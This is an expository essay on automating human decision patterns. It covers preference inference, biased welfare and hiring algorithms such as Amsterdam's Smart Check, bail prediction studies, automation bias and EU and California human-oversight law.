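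A second reviewer may add little if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If two reviewers each find 80 percent of faults independently, together they find 96 percent, but if their misses mostly overlap, the total stays close to 80 percent. Bun's translators and reviewers were all copies of Claude. Withholding the translator's reasoning kept the reviewers from being persuaded by it, but could not help them find faults that all the copies tend to miss.

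Edward Yang, who works on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, argues in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* that review within a team should mainly bring people to agree on what the system ought to do. His example is a language model that fills a program with checks for situations that can never arise. The programmer could have the model remove them without involving a reviewer. But if the programmer thinks the checks belong there, the programmer and the reviewer disagree about how the system works, which is worth discussing.

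Yang expects authors to fix mechanical faults before they ask for a review. If a change is hard to understand, he tells the model to try again until the result is obviously correct, since generating another version takes little effort. In the screening program, this would leave the reviewer free to ask what "experience" should mean and whether a break should count against anyone. A fall in written comments like the one He and colleagues measured could be a good sign if authors had already fixed the trivial faults. But about half of all pull requests at that company received only a silent approval, both before and after the change, which leaves no record that anyone discussed the purpose.

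Agreeing on what a change is for doesn't ensure that the code does it, so Yang's approach also needs tests and at least some close reading. It depends on authors describing their changes honestly. A team can also agree on a bad rule, as Tesla's did with the rolling stop.

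## Whether an undesirable pattern should be automated

A reviewer who finds that a hiring program marks down applicants with career breaks still has to decide whether this is a mistake. The employer's records show how often managers rejected such applicants, but not whether they should have.

### One behaviour, many possible goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied software that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Developers might need such software for a system meant to do better than people.

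Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, gives every possible action a score and so represents the person's goals. A planner, p, turns those goals into behaviour, and contains the person's skills, biases and bad habits. If π stands for what the person would do in every situation, then

p(R) = π

An observer can see π, but neither p nor R. Suppose a manager who has to choose between two equally able applicants always picks the one without a career break. At least three explanations fit:

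| Explanation | Score for picking the applicant without a break | Score for picking the other | How the manager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with goal R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| Perverse, with goal −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| Habit, with no goal | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores and avoids career breaks |

A record of the manager's choices cannot show which explanation is correct, because all three predict the same choices. But software designed to serve the manager's goals would avoid people with career breaks under the first explanation, seek them out under the second, and have no goal to serve under the third.

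Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goal R is compatible with any behaviour π, because for every R some planner produces π, even if only one that ignores R. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help. The software has no safe option either, because whatever it does, its regret under some goal is at least half the worst possible. Regret here is the gap between the best score the software could have achieved and the score it did achieve.

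When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Describing the perverse manager takes only two more minus signs than describing the rational one. Explaining the behavior as a habit requires no account of goals. A description that most people would find reasonable has to include a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a search for the simplest explanation would probably produce a useless one.

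The weakest part of the argument is the claim that reasonable descriptions are more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. Human goals and biases are complicated, but so is any complete description of human behaviour, and the shortest one might include those goals and biases. The argument may also prove too much, since someone could "explain" every physical event with a law stating that those events happen, yet physicists still find simple laws that work.

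This reply helps more with predicting managers' choices than with judging them. Calling a choice a mistake requires an account of the manager's goals, which a model can do without when it only predicts. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of the minus signs, since R and −R remain about equally simple.

### What assumptions and questions can add

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people rarely aim for the opposite of what they want. That would rule out the perverse manager, but not the one acting from habit.

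An employer can also ask managers whether a career break should count against an applicant. Some who regularly turn down applicants with breaks may say it should not, and this gap between what they do and what they approve of is useful evidence of a bad habit. But answering a question is also behaviour, so to rely on the answers, the employer has to assume that managers are sincere and that their considered views deserve more weight than their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values. The employer could vary the questions and ask applicants as well as managers.

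Reading the decision procedure can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and choosing to match his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. If her procedure estimates her chances from the cards and bets when they are good, she seems to want money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and bets when they are poor, she seems to want him to win. This works only if the parts of the procedure mean what their names suggest. Someone reading a screening program has to check the same thing about the word "experience".

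An employer does not need a complete theory of human goals to decide that parents should not lose jobs over a career break. But the employer has to make that decision, because modeling the managers more accurately will not settle it.

### When people break a rule for good reason

Some patterns break a written rule and are still worth keeping. Suppose a benefits office's rules require it to reject late forms. Last year it received 100 of them, and caseworkers accepted 20 because the applicants had been in hospital, but the records do not mention the hospital stays. A model fitted to these decisions gives every late form a score of 0.2. If the office accepts only forms that score above 0.5, it will reject every late form, including those from applicants who were in hospital, even though nobody decided to end that exception.

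The records would look the same if the caseworkers had accepted those 20 forms because they knew the applicants. To tell a sensible exception from favouritism, someone has to find out the reason and state it in the rule. Reviewers would probably approve "accept a late form if the applicant was in hospital" but not "accept a late form if the caseworker knows the applicant". The office could then add the hospital exception to its written rule and start recording hospital stays.

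A driver who crosses a double yellow line to get round a fallen tree has a similar defence, but one who crosses it to overtake a slow lorry does not, even though a camera may record nearly the same movement. An organisation that wants its software to make such exceptions should write them down. Where the law forbids an exception, the organisation has to ask lawmakers for a change, because having a reason is not enough, as the dispute over Tesla's rolling stop showed. Some good exceptions are too rare to list in advance, so people also need a way to bring an unusual case to someone who can depart from the rule.

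### The case against automating

A bad habit shared unevenly among twenty caseworkers harms only some applicants. If one model that has learned the habit replaces all twenty, it applies the habit to every applicant and can process thousands of cases before anyone notices. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to pick out possible childcare benefits fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

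O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the design of that system treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit. O'Sullivan adds that people whom a model rejects rarely see their score or the data behind it, so they have little basis for challenging the decision.

An undesirable pattern is even harder to escape if many institutions use the same model. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20 percent of good applicants. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing a single employer would not reveal the difference.

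Human managers fall somewhere between these extremes because they often share habits, so the calculation gives the possible size of the effect, not how common it is. O'Sullivan mentions *Mobley v. Workday*, an ongoing American lawsuit about hiring software, but a claim that such software discriminates does not by itself establish how often several employers reject the same person. Employers could reduce this overlap by using different models, since models of similar accuracy can disagree about the same person, as the two Florida rule lists did.

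Another objection applies even to a model that nobody else uses. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision on the prediction, as COMPAS does. They argue that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix technically and cancel out the promised benefits, so any such system should count as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. The 2024 version, based on a review of 387 reports, articles and other items, argues that these systems fail even by the standards used to justify them.

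A correct prediction may not show what to do. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems, but institutions need to know what effect an action will have. Suppose one defendant has a 40 percent chance of missing his court date, mostly because he forgets appointments, and another has a 30 percent chance for other reasons. A court that ranks them by risk will jail the first man before the second. If a text message would cut the first man's risk to 10 percent but not change the second's, the court has jailed the wrong man even though its prediction was accurate.

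In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on automated risk profiling in policing, migration and welfare (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*). It argues that the data needed to predict whether someone will commit a crime cannot exist, and that data about people are never neutral. The second argument also applies to human decisions, since caseworkers learn from a biased past too. A ban would stop a model from spreading caseworkers' habits, but it would not change how they make decisions.

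### The case for automating

*Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the fraud unit of the UWV, a Dutch benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Racisme en discriminatie bij UWV*, staff suspected this in 2025, and the agency's internal auditors then examined 1,682 files. The board received the results in December, but the minister learned of them only after journalists asked questions. Both reports attribute the fines to the conduct of an enforcement department, and neither attributes them to a model.

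Habits of this kind are difficult to prove from individual decisions, because a caseworker can give an acceptable reason for every fine and may believe it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that decisions can be easier to examine when an algorithm is involved. The algorithm's developers have to specify what it predicts and which data it uses, and investigators can inspect those choices. Investigators can also run the algorithm on the same application twice with one detail changed, which is hard to do with a caseworker who remembers the first application.

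Kleinberg and colleagues add that these benefits depend on someone keeping the training data and giving investigators access to the model. In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), they accept that algorithms, as people currently use them, can increase the risk of discrimination. Anyone could have tested the program at St George's, but no one reported it until two senior lecturers did.

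An institution can also correct a model in one place, while retraining twenty caseworkers takes longer and some may go back to their old habits. A bad rule is so harmful in a model because it is applied uniformly, but a correction, if it works, would apply just as widely.

### What the bail study found

The best-known evidence for automating comes from American bail hearings, where judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2017 working paper, estimated that using an algorithm to rank defendants by risk could reduce the jail population by 42.0 percent with no increase in crime. The share of Black and Hispanic people in jail would also fall. A national dataset gave similar results.

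The records show whether a released defendant missed court, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have. If judges jail people for good reasons that the data leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom, a model trained only on released defendants will underestimate the risk posed by those who were jailed.

The random assignment of cases to judges helps with this, because it should make different judges' defendants alike on average. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researcher starts with the lenient judges' 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the ten the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. The researcher then compares the remaining 80 with the strict judges' 80. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 miss court or commit crimes, the algorithm has chosen better than the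 strict judges. The researcher doesn't have to guess what anyone jailed by the lenient judges would have done if released.

The study found that strict judges drew their additional detainees from the whole range of predicted risk instead of adding the next-riskiest defendants. Choosing by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing 48.2 percent as many additional people. This comparison is more persuasive than the 42 percent estimate, which involves releasing people whom judges jailed and so depends more on assumptions about them. The researchers also calculated a worst case in which every jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

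The estimates assume that courts follow the algorithm, but judges who receive risk scores often override them. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the study considered only release or detention, not whether to set bail or how much. The study also didn't compare jail with reminding defendants of their court dates or giving them a lift to court.

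Wang and colleagues include pretrial risk prediction among the practices they oppose. The bail study seriously challenges their position because it compares predictions with what judges do. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who has worked on both bail and algorithmic discrimination, describes American criminal justice as "inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions, and disparate in its impacts". If he is right, rejecting an algorithm because it makes mistakes means keeping a process that may make more of them. The New York model also had a more reliable label than many risk scores. According to the digest, it predicted failure to appear in court, which depends less than a new arrest does on where police patrol.

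### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to automate a similar judgement fairly. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. It was supposed to send fewer people to investigators while finding a larger share of applications with errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

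Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the additive model described earlier, so people could inspect each feature's contribution. It used 15 features, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. The city also left out postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. A score above 0.56 marked an application for investigation. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public list of government algorithms, one employee then had to confirm that the case was worth investigating, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

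The weak point was the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, says the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people on welfare.

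The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men, whereas the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Many cities do not test the human process, so they would never have learned this about their staff.

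How unfair the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing to justify investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
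| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was worse for Dutch applicants by the last measure, because flags against them were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the figures in the second row so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

It could not equalise every row at once. Let b be the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, and f the share of the others whom the model wrongly flags. Then the figure in the second row is

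f × (1 − b)

The table implies that b is about 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent for Dutch ones. To bring both groups to 15 percent in the second row, f would have to be about 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 28 percent for Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch would still face a greater risk of investigation. Whether that is acceptable is a value judgement. The figures for b also come from the same disputed labels.

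To correct the model, the city reweighted the training cases. It gave investigation-worthy cases less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for the other cases. In the next test, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew. The city had not checked for that, and Lighthouse Reports found it later.

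The city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding those who deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which the city could have fixed. The direction of the bias was harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, much as the caseworkers had.

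That reversal may be partly due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise about 15 percent of the time even with no underlying difference. The published accounts do not include such a test. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but each month of testing would have subjected real applicants to needless investigations.

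Accounts also differ on how well the city could compare the model with its staff. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, says the pilot gave positive results on the chosen measures and ended because of political concerns.

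Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had asked the city to stop the project. It argued that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Its members had already persuaded the city to remove some variables, including age.

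Without the model, the caseworkers went back to screening applications themselves, with the same bias that the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". Van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated, but she and other advocates wanted the city to work on poverty and distrust instead. The result shows that a readable model, outside advice and a successful test on past applications were not enough to predict what would happen in use. It does not rule out correction in general, because the city tried only one method on one set of doubtful labels.

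### Four ways to respond

An institution that finds a bad habit in its records can automate it unchanged. This takes little effort and makes decisions more consistent, but consistency can make the habit worse. In the admissions example, ranking turned a panel's 60:40 split into 100:0. Consistency is a reason to automate a pattern only if those responsible would accept the pattern once someone stated it as a rule. In that case, they can write the rule down and defend it.

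Correcting the pattern first is most likely to work when success can be measured without relying on the old decisions. A court can record whether released defendants fail to appear, whichever judge released them. Amsterdam had mainly its own investigators' opinions, so neither the original model nor the corrected one had a reliable target. The city might have done better to start by having several investigators independently label the same sample and keeping only the cases on which they agreed, though their agreement could still reflect a shared habit. The institution also needs enough test cases to measure results for each group, and it needs to agree in advance on what result would make it stop.

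A third choice is to train a model on people's decisions and use it only to study those decisions. The bail study used an algorithm to predict what judges would do as well as what defendants would do. The results indicated that judges treated noise, meaning details that carry no information about risk, as if it were a signal. Amsterdam could do something similar with two readable models, one predicting which applications caseworkers flag and another predicting which ones contain serious errors. If a second registered address greatly raised the chance of a flag but not of an error, the city would have found a habit worth discussing with its staff. It would also need to investigate some unflagged applications to learn about the errors caseworkers miss.

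Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has described a more ambitious form of this called microscope AI, an idea he credits to Chris Olah. Developers would train a powerful model to predict something, study its internal workings to find out what it had learned, and give that knowledge to people, but the model would never act. This avoids the risk of a habit spreading through automated decisions, but it requires people to understand the model much better than they understand most large networks today. It also suits bail hearings better than driving, because drivers don't have time to consult findings before each turn. Exposing a habit also does not by itself end it, and the UWV's board had its auditors' findings for months before the press reported them.

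The remaining choice is to leave the decision to people, which makes sense when the relevant facts are not in any record or when the people affected have good reason to reject automation. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, offering welfare recipients a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI decisions only slightly. An institution that leaves decisions to its staff still has to measure how they treat different groups and act on the results, as it would with a model. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

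## Keeping people in control of automated decisions

When Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot went badly, a city official could take the whole model out of use. The employees who confirmed its flags could only overrule it on one application at a time. Policies often call both powers "human oversight", although different people hold them and they can fail for different reasons.

### Four powers

People can control an automated decision system by choosing its goal, approving its rule, correcting its single decisions or withdrawing it altogether.

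| Power | Information needed | Time needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | What the system will predict, what will happen to people as a result, and what the alternatives are | Weeks or months, before anyone builds it | To change the aim or refuse the project |
| Approving the rule | A readable rule, or test results for each group if nobody can read the rule | Enough to read or test it, and again after each change | To block its release |
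| Correcting single decisions | The facts of the case, including some that the model lacks | Minutes or hours per case | To overrule the model without penalty |
| Withdrawing the system | Errors, complaints and appeals across many decisions | Short enough to limit the harm | To switch it off and use something else |

The power to override individual decisions is a poor substitute for the power to change the software's goal. In the health care case described earlier, the software had the wrong goal, since it predicted cost instead of need. A doctor who noticed that one patient's score was too low could have found that patient a place, but the software would have made the same mistake with the next patient.

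*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out other terms that specialists often use. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The first two are forms of case oversight, in which a person approves or corrects individual automated decisions. Most of the laws described below rely on case oversight, so it matters whether people are good at it.

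### A hiring experiment with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés with the help of a simulated AI system. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were not professional recruiters, though many had some hiring experience.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him. Each remaining answer had two people from one group and one from the other, which showed which group the participant favoured.

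Participants first chose without recommendations. In later rounds, the system recommended the two groups equally, favoured one group moderately, or recommended only that group. For the moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates, and they also tested the same bias in reverse. The results for eight well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner, were:

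| The system's recommendations | Share that favoured White candidates | Estimated share of participants who chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Other candidates only | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the extreme bias only slightly. They had shown no significant preference when they worked alone, so the system introduced the bias.

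The four candidates were about equally qualified, so the recommendation may have served as a tie-breaker. The experiment therefore shows that human reviewers can fail to stop a bias, but not how often they would accept a plainly worse candidate. The résumés were also artificial. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain.

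One possible remedy was an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers already use such tests in bias training. Participants who took the test before screening résumés chose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes up to 13 percent more often. But the separate comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant, so the remedy needs another trial.

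Distrusting the system helped only in some cases. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, an extreme bias changed choices by about 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that training should cover unfamiliar biases as well as obvious ones.

### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose a model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision but accepts 90 percent of the wrong ones, correcting 100 errors and leaving 900. At five minutes a case, the review takes about 833 hours, or more than eight hours for each error corrected.

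The reviewer may also overturn decisions that were right. Let e be the model's error rate, a the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer accepts, and b the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns. The error rate after review is

a × e + b × (1 − e)

In this example, the review adds more errors than it removes if b is above about 1.1 percent. If the reviewer overturns 2 percent of the 9,000 right decisions, that adds 180 errors and brings the total to 1,080. The records would show 280 overrides, which might look like conscientious oversight. The organisation would have to learn which overrides were correct to find out whether it was.

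### Doctors and judges

Experts also follow bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

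Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. It depends partly on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Reviewers may also be least useful when the model is least accurate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people who monitored recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones.

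Rates of automation bias vary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, then saw advice and could change their answer. The study classed 9.0 percent of cases in one group and 3.9 percent in the other as automation bias. Answering first may have helped people resist this bias, but these figures alone cannot show that.

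Judges often ignore algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, found no evidence that judges rely on them too much. It describes the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received a score called the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. They did not differ significantly from judges without the score in how often they wrongly predicted or missed a new offence.

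People must be willing to disagree with an algorithm and must do so in the right cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90 percent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them chose their overrides no better than chance.

### Where people improved on the model

The other 10 percent of those judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Using the case files, *Man and machine* found that these better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. The sample had only 62 judges, but the result suggests that people add most when they use relevant facts that the model lacks.

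The quality of the model matters too. When researchers compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone, the judges made fewer errors about reoffending. Following the recommendations would have meant imposing cash bail more often than necessary. This result is consistent with the bail study described earlier, in which an algorithm seemed to choose better than judges, because that study used a different algorithm.

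*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found that professional recruiters made an AI system's lists more balanced. The study analysed 58,765 recruiting tasks over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The system recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could check its list and then search for more people, or skip it and search by themselves.

The study divides the rate at which available women appeared on a list by the rate for available men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, while 0.7 means that if 10 percent of the available men were on the list, 7 percent of the available women were.

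| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The program's top choices, for vacancies where recruiters checked its list | 0.71 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from that list | 0.79 |
| People they found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |
| Everyone they contacted for those vacancies | 0.85 |
| People whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.81 |

Several differences from the Washington experiment could explain the better result. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and sex from its recruiters. The recruiters also had a longer list to choose from and could search beyond it. Kaya and Bogers found that the ratio usually improved as recruiters looked at candidates more closely.

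The recruiters chose which lists to check, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.81 may partly reflect different kinds of vacancy. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is more convincing because both figures cover the same vacancies. But neither figure measures how well the candidates suited the jobs. Kaya works at Jobindex, which has an interest in the result.

### Green's case against human-oversight policies

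In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.

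Green then argues that these policies can make matters worse by making faulty systems look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it may change a sentence, in which case the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

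Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who supply and introduce a system to the people who use it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies that supplied the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks that the companies and the chief, who had chosen to introduce the system, bore more of the responsibility.

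He proposes "institutional oversight" in place of these policies. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm was and how much individual judgement the decision required. It could let a trustworthy algorithm largely take over a decision that needed little judgement, but would have to keep an untrustworthy one out of any decision that needed a lot.

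If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would first have to test the combination, with laypeople and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and could reject the system. Green models this on a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

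This proposal would strengthen the powers to choose the goal and approve the rule. Green's evidence that reviewers often fail is stronger than his evidence that oversight policies lead agencies to adopt bad systems, which rests on examples. Some agencies might have adopted the same systems even if nobody had been assigned to overrule those systems. Green also cites an exception to reviewers' general failure, in which staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

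Public review needs real authority to be useful. Amsterdam went ahead with its Smart Check pilot despite the Participation Council's objections.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore protects the power to correct single decisions. Green objects that an organisation might avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the computer's answers without thinking.

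The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores and lenders decided whether to grant loans, so it was unclear who had made the automated decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply to the score when a bank clerk makes the final decision on the loan.

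In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh the competing interests. The ruling gives people information they need to have a single decision corrected. Such an explanation would be easy with the Florida rule list. The 19-year-old man with a clean record could learn that the list would have predicted no arrest if he had been 21.

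The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and welfare. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. They can therefore correct single decisions and take the first step towards withdrawing a system, but the article does not guarantee that they will intervene in the right cases.

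Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it helps people get single decisions corrected. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same list of uses, so people probably can't rely on it until December 2027.

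California has a narrower law about work, Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the system's data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer cannot use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

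California's law mainly protects the power to correct individual decisions. It also restricts the goals employers may choose by banning the use of automated systems to infer an employee's protected status, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Dismissed workers must receive a notice and can ask for a description of their data. The state's labor commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

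But the law does not define "primarily". A reviewer who looks only at the data behind a productivity score might confirm an error in those data. The law also does not cover hiring, so it would not apply to the decisions in the Washington experiment. A broader bill would have covered hiring, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported that he called the bill "overly broad".

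### What people add and what it costs

One reason to keep people in control is that a person, unlike a model, can be held responsible for a decision. However, a recommendation may make reviewers feel less responsible. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation.

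More public scrutiny did not solve the problem. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain people, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed. As in Detroit, holding reviewers accountable does little about a bad system unless the people who chose it are also held accountable.

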